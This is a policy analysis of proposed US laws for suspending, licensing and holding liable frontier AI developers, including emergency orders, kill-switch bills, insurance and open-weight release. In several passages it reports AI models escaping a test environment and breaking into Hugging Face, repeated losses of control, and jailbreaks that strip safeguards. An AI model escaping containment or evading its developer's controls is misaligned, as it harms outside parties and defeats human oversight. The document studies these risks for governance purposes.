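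Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, according to Targeted News Service. Hashim and colleagues describe it as a full licensing regime in which private verifiers do the assessments. Its main advantage is that a dangerous model does not reach the public just because officials were too busy to object.

Requiring approval delays every covered model, including the harmless ones. If a developer replaces its best model every four months and approval takes two, customers go without each model for half the time it would have been the newest. The regulator would also have to make more than one decision a week, based on Epoch AI's median projection of nearly 70 new models a year above 10²⁶ operations.

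To license models, a regulator must also be able to tell whether a model is safe. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) warned that proposed federal rules depended on evaluation methods, measures of loss of control and certified assessors that did not yet exist. It also warned that Congress could override state laws first and replace them only years later. The MONITOR Act reduces that risk because it leaves stronger state laws in place, but it would still need the tests.

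Congress has considered compulsory government review before. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Hawley and Blumenthal introduced in 2025, would have given the Energy Department 90 days to set up a testing programme and fined developers at least $1 million a day for not complying (Legisletter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025)).

Under the SAFE AI Act draft, officials would write safety standards, test models against them and block those that seemed unacceptably dangerous. Its sponsors also want "targeted emergency authority", according to the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). The draft's main weakness is its delayed start. If Congress passed it in March 2027, most of its measures would begin in September 2028, and developers could release several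 generations of models before then. The emergency power would cover part of that gap.

### The FRONTIER Act's emergency orders

The FRONTIER Act has no licence and, in the description of Hashim and colleagues, no binding federal safety standards. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on LessWrong, calls it "a visibility bill at heart". But it does let the government stop a model in an emergency. The bill has been with House committees since 23 July, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). Under the July text from the U.S. House of Representatives, the power works as follows:

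1. The Secretary of Commerce makes a preliminary determination that a model presents an imminent catastrophic risk and issues a provisional order. The developer first gets notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless the Secretary explains in writing why there is no time.
2. The developer has ten days to request a hearing. The Secretary must hold it and decide within 30 days of the request, and has to show that "adequate evidence" supports the order.
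3. The provisional order lapses after 45 days, or seven days after the hearing decision if that comes sooner.
4. To keep the model suspended, the Secretary must issue a final order with written findings before the provisional order lapses. A final order lasts up to 90 days. The Secretary can renew it only after a new finding based on the facts at that time.
5. The developer can challenge a final order in the federal district court in Washington. The court can overturn it if it is arbitrary, an abuse of discretion or otherwise unlawful. The order stays in force during the case unless the court suspends it.

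A first suspension can therefore last about 135 days before the Secretary has to look at the facts again. The developer can also apply to have the order lifted, and must get an answer within 14 days.

An order can cover only particular users, uses or channels, or apply only until certain safeguards are in place. This makes it much easier to keep an order proportionate than if it had to shut down the whole model. For the hospital model, the Secretary could restrict cyber functions to approved customers and leave its other functions unrestricted.

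Anyone who breaks an order faces a civil penalty of up to $10 million a day. A company with $30 billion in annual revenue takes in about $82 million a day, so it might consider paying rather than complying. Executives would probably worry more about the criminal penalty of up to ten years in prison for a wilful violation.

The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as "a present or impending catastrophic risk", and a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk of mass casualties or very large damage. Read literally, this definition requires the risk to be present or impending, but the harm could still be years away. For example, a model that could help someone make a biological weapon over two years would pose a present risk today. A company would reply that "imminent" must add something, or Congress would not have used the word. Legislators should settle this in the text, because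 the power to delay or stop a model would be much broader under the literal reading.

Apart from constitutional claims, no court can review a provisional order until the Secretary issues a final one. So a Secretary could suspend a model for 45 days during a competitor's launch, let the order lapse and never have to defend it before a judge. The bill limits this kind of abuse by forbidding a second provisional order on the same facts and by requiring the Secretary to notify Congress within three days. It would be better to let a court lift a provisional order that had no reasonable basis.

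The Secretary must also consult the Under Secretary for AI security, but can overrule that official. If the department has published methods for judging the danger, the Secretary must apply them before making a final finding. A Secretary can avoid this requirement by not publishing any methods, so the bill should require publication.

Under the sponsors' June draft, a state or federal attorney general could instead ask a court to block a product that a verifier found too dangerous to release, as the Washington Examiner's *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate* explains. The July text allows faster action but gives one political appointee much more control.

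### Anthropic's framework and draft bill

In its *Advanced AI Framework* of June 2026, Anthropic (2026) set out several options for blocking models and left policymakers to choose among them. A government agency could act in any of these cases:

- the developer had not published its required reports or evaluations
- the outside evaluator was biased or unqualified
- the evaluator had too little time or access
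- the developer's or evaluator's assessment found a significant risk of catastrophe despite the safeguards

The agency could then seek fines, a ban on deploying further models until the developer had corrected the violation or, in extreme cases, limits on models already in use. As safeguards, a law could require the agency to go to court, with temporary measures for imminent dangers, and forbid it to act on its own assessment of the risk. The second rule would prevent an official from inventing a danger, but it would also prevent the agency from acting on a real danger that its own scientists had found if the developer and its evaluator had both missed it.

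The draft bill that *Politico* published in October is narrower. The government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of harm above SB 53's casualty or damage threshold, and only if the harm would come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls. Unlike SB 53, the draft does not include chemical weapons. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) says an Anthropic spokesperson confirmed the draft and said it represented the framework's proposals.

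Under the draft bill described in *Draft bill tied to Anthropic would let courts halt AI models* (Rijo, 2026), a single federal court in Washington would decide whether to suspend a model, and the first suspension would last 45 days. The bill's text was unfinished, with penalty amounts and some time limits still blank or in brackets.

The FRONTIER Act also has a 45-day period, but the Secretary can start it alone. Under Anthropic's draft, Commerce has to make a detailed case before a judge, who decides every question without deferring to the department or the outside evaluators. Hashim (2026) argues in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that this could make it harder to stop a dangerous model than it is today. Under the draft, the judge must consider the harm that an order would do to the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode objected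 that the draft does not tell the judge to consider the harm of leaving the model available. The ordinary test for an injunction covers both kinds of harm.

There is a reasonable case for an independent judge, because a court has no launch schedule to protect, has no quarrel with a particular company, and must give reasons. But a judge who knows little about AI may need weeks to understand a dispute between experts, and refusing to defer to the department's scientists makes this harder. The draft would be more balanced if the judge compared the harm on both sides and gave the technical findings some weight.

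The draft would also stop state legislatures and courts from suspending models because of catastrophic risk. This is hard to reconcile with the framework, in which Anthropic opposed overriding state laws without a federal regime at least as strong as Anthropic's strongest proposals. After the leak, Anthropic's head of federal affairs called the wording on state laws "not precise enough" and promised to revise it.

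### How the government stopped Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 2 June, President Trump signed an order on voluntary review that was weaker than an earlier version, with a review of up to 30 days instead of 90. TensorFeed reports that the administration withdrew the earlier version on 28 May, hours before the planned signing, after calls from David Sacks, Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg.

Ten days later the government used a compulsory power. The Commerce Department placed export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and from 12 June nobody could use either model. The fullest account comes from Roll Call, which relies on Anthropic's statements for the evidence and for the reason all users lost access:

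- **What the department ordered.** It barred foreign nationals from using the two models. It did not order Anthropic to withdraw them from everyone. Anthropic did so because it "had no reliable way to verify nationality in real-time".
- **On what authority.** The department used export controls. These normally rest on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, under which giving controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States can count as an export.
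- **On what evidence.** The government had learned of a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. The model would then identify security flaws and demonstrate how to exploit them.
- **How it ended.** The department lifted the controls later in June, and Anthropic made the models available again. The interruption therefore lasted at most 18 days.

The evidence concerned a real danger, since a model that finds software flaws and shows how to use them can help an attacker. But the order was poorly matched to that danger. It restricted foreign users, although many criminals are American and many foreign users are programmers who want to repair their own software. It also covered Mythos 5, although the reported weakness was in Fable 5. An order to disable the cyber functions until Anthropic had fixed the filters would probably have addressed the danger with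 much less disruption.

Anthropic also had few legal protections. Congress has exempted most decisions under the 2018 act from ordinary judicial review. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary would have had to state a basis for the order, set conditions for lifting it and, if time allowed, let Anthropic repair the safeguards first.

However, the FRONTIER Act might not have prevented the episode. The act makes its emergency power the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model because it poses an imminent catastrophic risk. But an official could argue that an export control has a different purpose, such as keeping sensitive technology from foreign governments. If Congress wants to prevent this, it should apply the same safeguards to any federal order that makes a model unavailable to most of its users, whatever the stated reason.

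### What the July hack would have triggered

Roll Call reports that one of the OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 was "yet to be released". The table shows how each power would apply to a similar escape from a test environment.

| Power | Before the escape | After the escape |
|---|---|---|
| June order on voluntary review | No, because OpenAI was testing the models and not submitting them for release | No power to order a halt |
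| MONITOR Act approval | No, because approval concerns release | The regulator could take the escape into account before approving the new model |
| SAFE AI Act draft | Possibly, if the test counted as internal deployment | Yes, if officials found a serious and immediate danger |
| FRONTIER Act incident report | No | Yes, because loss of control counts even if nobody is hurt |
| FRONTIER Act emergency order | Only if officials already knew of an imminent catastrophic risk | Only if such a risk remained |
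| Anthropic's draft | Only if Commerce could prove the risk to a court | Same |
| Lieu and Moran's "kill switch" bill | OpenAI would have needed a way to shut the model down | Homeland Security could order a shutdown for loss of control |

Most of these powers would have been useless beforehand because officials did not know about the danger, and even OpenAI allegedly found out late. A shutdown mechanism also has little value if nobody notices when it is needed.

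Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary could have ordered a halt only by finding that something much worse than the July hack might follow. That finding is plausible because a model that breaks into one company can break into others. But OpenAI could have responded that it had already ended the test.

The "kill switch" bill, from Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, would require less proof because loss of control would be enough to justify an order. Companies that ignored a shutdown order would face penalties of up to $20 million a day, and those without a working shutdown mechanism up to $2 million. The federal cybersecurity agency would decide which companies, models and incidents the rules covered. If the rules covered every loss of control, officials could have many cases to handle, since OpenAI has counted more than 80 during its tests. Limiting the rules to models that enter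 an outsider's systems would reserve shutdown orders for the serious cases.

Congress could also require a short, automatic pause in testing. If a model reached an outside system without permission, the developer would have to stop similar tests until an independent expert confirmed that the test environment was secure. The pause would take effect without anyone having to predict a catastrophe, and the developer could continue its other work.

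### Internal use and the pace of development

Requiring a licence to release a model does not address the dangers of using it internally. If officials can stop only releases, a developer may even have a reason to keep a dangerous model in-house, where fewer outsiders can examine it.

Disclosure is the lightest remedy. Anthropic's framework would require risk reports to cover models that a company uses internally if they are substantially riskier than those it offers to customers. The SAFE AI Act draft would go much further by having the government test models before companies deploy them internally.

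It is hard to decide when internal deployment begins. Developers run unfinished models thousands of times during training, and a regulator could not approve each run. A workable rule might apply when a model first gets access to the internet or the company's source code or passwords, or when it starts long tasks without a person approving each step. The rule could also apply to tests in an environment with any connection to the outside. The environment for OpenAI's July test had one, so the rule would have covered that test before anything went wrong.

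According to Hashim and colleagues, the SAFE AI Act draft would also let the Commerce Department's testing centre limit the speed of development by requiring companies to follow "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" or on what goes into developing them. The centre could also require a specified level of human oversight, which would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research.

Limits on inputs are easier to check than limits on capabilities, but they don't account for better algorithms. Ho and colleagues estimated that better algorithms make each operation six times as effective each year. At that rate, even if officials allowed training compute only to double each year, effective compute would grow twelvefold. A limit on capabilities would avoid this problem, but officials would need an agreed way to measure progress. METR and Anthropic had trouble determining whether progress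 at one company had doubled, even with access to its internal data.

A limit in one country could also let developers elsewhere catch up. In July, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies, including chief executives, signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement in which they asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for pacing automated AI development. The Office of Rep. Whitesides presents the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act as a response. The bill would have the government track how AI systems carry out AI research, without limiting that research. A monitoring duty should come first because officials cannot enforce a limit on something they cannot measure. They could still require human approval for particularly dangerous steps, such as letting a model change the system that monitors it.

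### How much proof to require

People who want officials to act early point out that some harms, such as the release of an engineered virus, cannot be undone. Schiff (2026), in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, adds that Congress waited too long to regulate social media and should not repeat the mistake with AI.

The grounding of the Boeing 737 MAX supports the case for emergency powers. A crash in October 2018 killed 189 people, but regulators let the aircraft keep flying. A second crash in March 2019 killed 157. The United States grounded the aircraft three days later, after most other countries had done so. The 737 MAX had already passed the certification required of every new airliner, so a licence does not remove the need for an emergency power. With a mass-casualty weapon, officials may not have a smaller accident to learn from first.

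Wrongly blocking a model also harms people. If officials delay a model that is good at finding security flaws, hospitals may go without software fixes while attackers use other tools. Companies may lose customers and investors for good, even if a judge later rules in their favour.

An administration could also misuse this power politically, by suspending the model of a company that had criticised it and sparing a donor's. Hashim attributes the weakness of Anthropic's draft to its experience with a "capricious" executive. Anthropic is protecting its own interests, but other companies could face the same treatment. Its framework includes a good safeguard, which is to hold all models of equivalent capability to the same standards. If two models fail the same test, an official who blocks only one should have to explain why.

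Requiring proof that harm is more likely than not would be too strict a standard for the worst dangers. If a model has a 30% chance of enabling a $100 billion attack, the expected loss is $30 billion, but a court applying that standard could not stop the model because the attack probably will not happen.

A low standard, though, will stop many harmless models. Suppose developers release 100 covered models a year, and one is that dangerous. A test detects a dangerous model 90% of the time and wrongly flags 10% of the harmless ones. If officials block every model the test flags, about 92% of the models they block will be harmless.

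Keeping the first suspension order short would reduce this cost. In the next table, which uses invented figures, each day of suspension costs $20 million, and suspending the dangerous model gives its developer time to halve the chance of an attack. In the second column, officials suspend a flagged model for ten days, run another test with the same error rates, and continue the suspension only if the model fails again.

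| Average per year | 45-day order for every flagged model | Ten days, then 35 more only after a second failed test |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless models suspended for 45 days | 9.9 | 1.0 |
| Expected harm avoided | $13.5 billion | $12.2 billion |
| Cost of suspensions | $9.7 billion | $3.4 billion |
| Net gain | $3.8 billion | $8.7 billion |

The two-step order gives up a little protection but avoids most wrongful suspensions. This result depends on the second test making different mistakes from the first, so another team should run the second test with other methods. The result also depends on the size of the danger. If the attack would cost $10 billion, both policies would lose money, and officials should ask for stronger evidence before stopping a model.

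This supports a sliding scale. An official could suspend a model for about ten days on credible evidence of a catastrophic danger, or restrict only its dangerous functions. A longer suspension would need a second assessment and a prompt decision by a judge, and the government would carry the burden of proof. Developers of open-weight models could reasonably face a stricter rule before publication, because suspending a model after its weights are published has almost no effect.

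## Liability, including for open-weight and modified models

A court hearing a claim for damages considers harm that has already happened, when people know more about its cause, while officials who want to stop a model usually have to rely on predictions. Liability also doesn't require sorting models into tiers, because a developer stands to pay more if its model can do more harm.

### How liability scales with danger

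Under the law of negligence, a developer pays only if it failed to take reasonable care. In 1947 the American judge Learned Hand expressed the test as a formula. Leaving out a precaution is careless if

*B < P × L*

where *B* is the cost of the precaution, *P* is the probability of the harm it would prevent and *L* is the size of that harm. This is close to the break-even formula for an audit.

The maker of an email-sorting program does not need a filter that costs $2 million a year if the program could cause at most $1 million in harm. But if a model has a 1-in-10,000 chance each year of enabling a $100 billion attack, the expected loss is $10 million a year, and a developer that leaves out a $2 million filter able to prevent the attack is careless. The law requires more care with the second product even though legislators have not distinguished between the two.

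Strict liability makes the developer pay for the harm no matter how careful the developer was. American courts already apply it to companies that blast rock and to people who keep wild animals. The amount the developer can expect to pay also rises with the expected harm.

Negligence and strict liability differ most when some danger remains after every reasonable precaution. Under negligence, a careful developer pays nothing for the resulting harm, so it has little financial reason to ask whether it should release the model at all. Strict liability gives it a financial reason to ask that question and to find precautions that a judge would never have thought of.

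### An attack on a hospital chain

In a hypothetical case, a criminal gang uses a hosted chatbot to break into a hospital chain's network. Emergency departments close for three days, 12 patients die and the hospitals lose $400 million. Two weeks earlier, a researcher had told the developer about a jailbreak that made the model write working attacks. Fixing it would have cost $3 million. Nobody can catch the gang, so the families and the hospitals sue the developer for negligence. The attack is too small to count as a catastrophe under SB 53, but a negligence claim doesn't require a minimum amount of harm.

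The families and hospitals must first show that the developer owed them a duty of care. Courts rarely require anyone to protect strangers from criminals, but a developer that supplies a tool has done more than fail to protect them. The families have a better claim than the hospitals, whose losses are purely financial, because American courts often refuse to compensate such losses. In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, Ramakrishnan wants courts to extend the duty to economic and emotional injury when a model behaves much like a person committing a serious wrong.

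The next element is breach, the failure to take reasonable care. Valuing each life at $10 million, as regulators usually do, puts the cost of the attack at $520 million. Suppose there was a 5% chance of such an attack within a year and the fix would have halved it. The fix would then have cost $3 million and saved $13 million on average, so leaving it out was careless.

The families may struggle to prove this, since the evidence is in the developer's files. Ramakrishnan suggests borrowing a "malfunction doctrine" from product liability. If a model does something closely resembling a crime, or clearly fails to meet legitimate expectations of safety, the case could go to a jury without further evidence of carelessness. The doctrine might cover a chatbot that helped break into a hospital.

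The families must also prove causation, meaning that the attack would probably have failed without the model. If such gangs succeed 10% of the time with other tools and 15% with the model, 10 of every 15 successful attacks would have happened anyway. The chance that the model made the difference is then only one in three, and the families lose. If the model raises the success rate to 25%, that chance is 60%, and they can prove causation. Without more specific evidence, the developer is liable only if the model more than doubles the attacker's chance of success. The developer's logs could provide that evidence if they showed that the gang had failed repeatedly until the model wrote the attack.

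The developer's best defence is that the gang's crime broke the legal link between its carelessness and the deaths. After the Oklahoma City bombing killed 168 people in 1995, victims sued the maker of the fertiliser allegedly used in the bomb. A federal appeals court rejected their claim, partly because the company could not have foreseen the crime. But a crime does not break the link if the risk of that crime is what made the conduct careless. A developer that has just read a report on how to make its model write cyberattacks will find it hard to argue that a cyberattack was unforeseeable.

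The families therefore have a fairly strong case, mainly because of the researcher's warning. Under strict liability they would still have to prove causation, but not breach. Courts have been reluctant to apply traditional strict liability to deliberate crimes by outsiders, so a statute on AI should say expressly whether strict liability covers them.

Some writers would rely more on contracts. A contributor to a discussion on Hyperdimensional, a newsletter on AI policy, argues that contracts can deal with some harms to third parties but accepts that they do not address catastrophic ones. The hospital chain could have negotiated terms with its software suppliers, but its patients had no contract with the chatbot's developer.

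### SB 1047's duty of reasonable care

California's SB 1047 would have required developers of covered models to take reasonable care to avoid producing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of causing or materially enabling a critical harm. It would also have barred them from releasing a model if that risk was unreasonable.

Only the attorney general could have enforced this duty. A court would have considered the quality of the developer's safety protocol, whether the developer followed it, how it compared with those of similar developers, and how rigorously the developer had investigated the risks. The attorney general could have asked for a court order, damages and, in bad cases, punitive damages. If a violation caused death, injury or property damage, or posed an imminent threat to public safety, the court could have added a penalty of up to 10% of the cost of the model's training compute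 for a first violation and up to 30% for later ones. If that compute cost $100 million, the first penalty could have reached $10 million.

Negligence law already requires reasonable care, so the bill changed less than its opponents sometimes suggested. It mainly added a way for the state to sue before anyone was hurt. An essay in Lawfare argued that an earlier version of the bill, which required a developer's safety plan to give "reasonable assurance" against critical harm, was too weak. It said a company should face consequences for a catastrophe whether or not the attorney general could prove that the company's plan fell short. Under strict liability, the essay argued, developers would focus on what makes a system safe instead of on meeting formal requirements.

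Legislators have revived the idea several times since the veto. Illinois representative Daniel Didech's *Artificial Intelligence Public Safety and Child Protection Transparency Act* would bar large developers from using or deploying a frontier model if doing so posed an unreasonable catastrophic risk. Stan reports that in September 2026 Senate negotiators were considering a federal duty to design products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks.

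### Newer proposals

The hacks of 2026 moved the debate towards harm that models cause without being asked to. According to Hashim and colleagues, the draft SAFE AI Act would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. Representative Trahan's draft CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue when AI agents cause harm (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*).

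Senator Hawley prefers a rule based on fault. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) describes his plan to make companies liable for reckless design and users liable for reckless deployment. Recklessness normally means ignoring a known danger, so it is harder to prove than carelessness. *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026) reports that the bill, which Hawley introduced with Senator Chris Murphy, also covers criminal liability for hacking. At a Senate hearing, the law professor Paul Ohm warned that criminal laws often require proof of intent, a standard written for humans, and urged Congress to adopt strict liability.

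The broadest text, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (2026), or ARCH Act, is a model bill for state legislatures that would declare developing and releasing frontier models an abnormally dangerous activity. Developers would be liable for catastrophic harm regardless of fault, and could not use the model's unexpected behavior as a defense. The bill defines catastrophic harm as harm involving 100 deaths, 500 substantial injuries, over $1 billion in property damage, or significant disruption of critical infrastructure.

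| Rule | What the victim must show | The hospital attack | OpenAI's July hack of Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary negligence | Lack of reasonable care | Probably covered, given the warning | Covered if OpenAI's containment was careless |
| Hawley–Murphy bill | Reckless design, for a claim against the developer | Covered if ignoring the warning was reckless | Covered if the test's design was reckless |
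| SAFE AI Act draft | An unintended action by the model against a third party | Probably not covered, because the gang intended the attack | Probably covered |
| ARCH Act | Catastrophic harm caused by the model | Covered only if closing the hospitals disrupted critical infrastructure enough | Not covered, because the harm was too small |

SAFE's rule suits loss of control well. Hugging Face, for example, was not involved in OpenAI's test and could do little to make it safer. But the word "unintended" needs a definition, because the gang intended the hospital attack while the developer presumably did not want it.

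The ARCH Act adds up deaths, injuries and property damage over 12 months, so it can cover losses that SB 53's single-incident rule leaves out. If break-ins through one model's faulty code cost $5 billion over three years, they would average about $1.7 billion a year and could qualify. The ARCH Act does not settle whether a criminal's act breaks the causal link between the developer and the harm, a serious omission in a bill meant partly for mass-casualty attacks.

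Two other bills take opposite approaches to ordinary products. The AI LEAD Act, which Hawley and Senator Dick Durbin introduced in 2025, would classify AI systems as products and allow claims when they cause harm. Reason's *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI* (2025) argued that this bill and another from Hawley would set back American AI and the economy. The RISE Act would instead protect developers from some lawsuits if they disclosed how their models work. A developer would lose that protection if it acted recklessly or missed a 30-day deadline for updates, according to VentureBeat's *Senator's RISE Act would require AI developers to list training data*. The disclosures could be useful, but the bill's protection covers only professional uses, so it would do little about terrorists or escaped AI agents.

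### What a developer can afford to lose

A $1 million fine means little to a company that takes in $30 billion a year. A court award could be far larger, but plaintiffs can collect only what the company and its insurers can pay.

Suppose a model has a 1% yearly chance of causing a $100 billion loss, and a safeguard that costs $400 million a year would halve the chance. The safeguard is worth buying for society, because it prevents $500 million of expected harm each year. Whether it is worth buying for the developer depends on how much the developer can lose:

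| Most the developer can lose | What the safeguard saves the developer each year | Worth $400 million to the developer? |
|---|---|---|
| A $1 million fine | $5,000 | No |
| Assets of $200 million | $1 million | No |
| Assets of $20 billion | $100 million | No |
| The full $100 billion | $500 million | Yes |

The safeguard would pay for itself only if the developer had about $80 billion to lose. Google's parent company made about $100 billion in profit in 2024, so the threat of a lawsuit could influence it a good deal. The owners of a start-up with an equally dangerous model know that it would go bankrupt long before it had paid its victims. Liability is therefore least effective against small developers, which size-based laws also tend to miss.

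Gabriel Weil, a law professor, has proposed that courts impose punitive damages after an accident that could easily have become a catastrophe. The amount would reflect the part of the risk that nobody could insure or pay for.

In the example, a developer with $20 billion in assets would leave $80 billion of the loss unpaid. At a 1% yearly chance, the developer would not have to pay for $800 million a year of expected harm. If the same weakness causes a minor accident in one year out of ten, punitive damages of $8 billion per accident would add that $800 million a year to the developer's expected liability. The developer could pay $8 billion. The safeguard would then be worth its cost if it also halved the chance of minor accidents.

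American courts could not easily do this under existing law. Punitive damages usually require malice or something close to it, and the Supreme Court has held that few awards above nine times the victim's compensation will satisfy the Constitution. An $8 billion award after a $10 million accident would be 800 times the compensation. A legislature could authorize a civil penalty instead, but a court would still have to estimate how close the accident came to a catastrophe, and its estimate could be wrong by a factor of ten.

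### Compulsory insurance

A law could require developers to buy insurance before they release a dangerous model. Victims would have some money to claim even if the developer went bankrupt. Insurers would also have a reason to inspect developers and charge less to those with good safeguards, much as boiler insurers in the nineteenth century sent engineers to look for cracks. If a start-up could not afford the premium, that would be some evidence, before release, that its model was dangerous.

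Insurance helps less with the largest losses. If the developer with $20 billion in assets also had to carry $10 billion of cover, the safeguard would save it and its insurer $150 million a year in expected payments, still well below the $400 million cost. Insurers also have little past data for setting prices, and one flaw in a popular model could produce thousands of claims on the same day. The insurance industry pays more than $100 billion for natural disasters in many years, but that total is spread over many companies and events.

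Developers can buy some insurance. The *Financial Times* reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had up to $300 million in coverage for new AI risks, though one of the newspaper's sources put the figure lower. A $300 million policy would cover only 0.3% of a $100 billion loss. The next month the newspaper reported that several large American insurers, including W. R. Berkley, had sought permission to exclude AI claims from business policies. If a law required developers to carry far more insurance for a model than insurers were willing to sell, it would in effect ban that model.

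The United States faced this problem with nuclear power. Each plant must carry $500 million of insurance. If an accident costs more, the owners of all the country's reactors contribute, which raises the total to about $16 billion. Their liability ends there, and Congress decides what to do about any further losses. A similar pool for AI would give developers a reason to monitor one another's safety practices. But it would leave most of a $100 billion loss with the public, so it could only supplement the other duties.

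### Models that anyone can modify

Publishing a model's weights makes liability harder to apply, because the developer loses control of the copies. Users can also remove its safeguards cheaply. In 2023, three researchers spent less than $200 to undo the safety training of Meta's Llama 2 chat models, including the 70-billion-parameter version.

Proof is harder as well. If the hospital gang had run an open-weight model on its own computers, it might have left no logs of which model it used. California's Supreme Court dealt with a similar problem in 1980, when people harmed by a drug could not tell which company had made the pills. It let them claim from the manufacturers in proportion to each one's share of the market. Courts could not easily do the same for AI, because download figures are a poor guide to which model a criminal chose.

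Even when the model is known, both its original developer and the person who modified it may have contributed to the harm. Someone who only removes a model's refusals adds no dangerous knowledge, so most of the danger comes from the original developer, whereas someone who trains a harmless model on dangerous virus data creates the danger themselves. A fair rule would hold original developers responsible for what their models could do at release with the safeguards removed, and modifiers responsible for the abilities they add and for knowingly removing safeguards from a dangerous model.

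Current rules and proposals mostly divide responsibility in other ways:

| Rule | When the modifier takes on a developer's responsibility |
|---|---|
| Early SB 1047 | Never, for a model derived from an existing one |
| Final SB 1047 | After fine-tuning with at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations that cost over $10 million |
| SB 53 | When the modifier's own training compute exceeds 10²⁶ operations |
| EU AI Act, under the Commission's guidelines | Generally when the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute |
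| AI LEAD Act | When a deployer substantially alters or misuses the system |
| ARCH Act | Only if the modifier is itself a frontier developer |

*Q&A on Proposed SB 1047* is the source for the bill's early version, and California State Assembly analysts describe the later rule that treated some fine-tuned models as new ones. UIC Law Library's *AI as a Product* explains how the AI LEAD Act treats deployers.

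The compute tests are clear, but they measure how much computing a modification uses rather than how dangerous it makes the model. A $200 modification that removes every safeguard falls far below all of them. That leaves the original developer responsible under SB 1047 and nobody responsible for the change under SB 53. The ARCH Act exempts the small modifier from strict liability, though victims could still sue under ordinary law.

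The Future of Life Institute (2026) uses a better test in a separate model bill on product liability. The developer counts as the manufacturer unless someone "substantially and unforeseeably" alters the model. Removing a model's refusals is a substantial but foreseeable change, so the developer would remain responsible. The test's outcome is harder to predict than a compute threshold's, because a court would have to decide what the developer could have foreseen.

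The new EU product liability directive applies to products put on the market after 9 December 2026. It makes manufacturers strictly liable for death, injury and some other harm from defective products, including software. Someone who substantially modifies a product outside the manufacturer's control counts as a manufacturer. If a defect contributed to the harm, a third party's act does not reduce the manufacturer's liability. This would help the families in the hospital case if they could show that the weak filter was a defect. The directive exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. Lawyers will probably argue about whether a company that publishes model weights to attract customers is acting commercially.

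The EU has no matching rules for claims based on fault, because the Commission withdrew its proposed AI Liability Directive. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) talks with Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament, about the gaps this left and how hard it is to assign responsibility among the many companies that help build and supply an AI system.

### Whether liability would end open release

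Opponents argue that no sensible company would publish a model if it were liable for whatever strangers did with the model. Alliance for the Future's *The Wrong Fix*, an attack on New York's RAISE Act, compares this to holding Ford responsible every time a criminal misuses one of its cars. Much of the industry wants to protect open release. Masnick (2026) recounts that Nvidia organised a letter against restrictions on open-weight models in July 2026, and that OpenAI and Google signed it a few days later but Anthropic did not.

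The comparison with Ford is weaker than it looks, because carmakers do pay for defective designs and a criminal with a car cannot kill thousands of people. Liability for catastrophic harm would also not affect most open models, since they could not cause such harm. The rule is meant to discourage the publication of models that would probably do more harm than good once anyone could use them without safeguards.

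But opponents of strict liability have a better argument, which is that most of an open model's benefits go to people other than its developer. Suppose an open model brings $5 billion of benefits to researchers, small companies and other users, earns its developer $100 million, and causes $1 billion of expected harm. Society gains $4 billion from the release. Under strict liability, the developer expects to lose $900 million, so it keeps the weights private. A company that sells access can recover some of its liability costs from customers, while one that gives its model away cannot.

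This supports a negligence rule for most open releases. A developer could get protection from further liability if it had tested the model with its safeguards removed, trained a copy to be as dangerous as possible, and found that neither version gave serious help with mass-casualty weapons or major cyberattacks. It would lose the protection if it hid or ignored a bad result. Strict liability would apply mainly to developers that released a model despite evidence of severe danger or without looking for such evidence.

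The ARCH Act makes a smaller concession for open releases, covering only reasonably foreseeable catastrophic harm within five years. This gives developers some certainty, although an attack six years later could be just as foreseeable.

In a statement on Senator Chuck Schumer's website, Mackenzie Arnold warned that strict liability for stolen or leaked weights could encourage developers to publish their weights, since public weights can't be stolen. Arnold suggested a safe harbour, or limiting the rule to the largest developers. Applying the same standard to published weights would also remove the incentive to publish.

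Foreign developers are harder to hold liable, and many leading open-weight models come from Chinese companies. Under the AI LEAD Act, a deployer may be held liable in place of a developer that is insolvent or outside the court's jurisdiction, according to Leake & Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers*. This would give an American company a reason to check a Chinese model before building a service on it, but it would not deter a criminal who downloaded the same model.

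### How far open models trail closed ones

The capability gap between open and closed models affects how much danger an open release adds. In late 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the best open models were about three months behind the best closed ones in general ability, while the UK's AI Security Institute estimated the gap at four to eight months.

There is less evidence about dangerous abilities. Before publishing its gpt-oss models in August 2025, OpenAI trained a copy of the larger one to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking. The copy still did worse than o3, a closed model that OpenAI had released in April and rated below its High capability level. It was at most slightly more capable in biology than other open models. These results were good evidence for releasing gpt-oss, but they cannot justify releasing a much stronger model in 2026.

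OpenAI placed Astra at its Critical level in September 2026. If open models still trail closed ones by three to eight months, and that gap applies to hacking, an open model could match Astra between December 2026 and May 2027. Defenders would have until then to use closed models to find and repair flaws. A few months may be enough for a software company to fix its main products, but many hospitals take longer to install updates, and biological defences take even longer to put in place.

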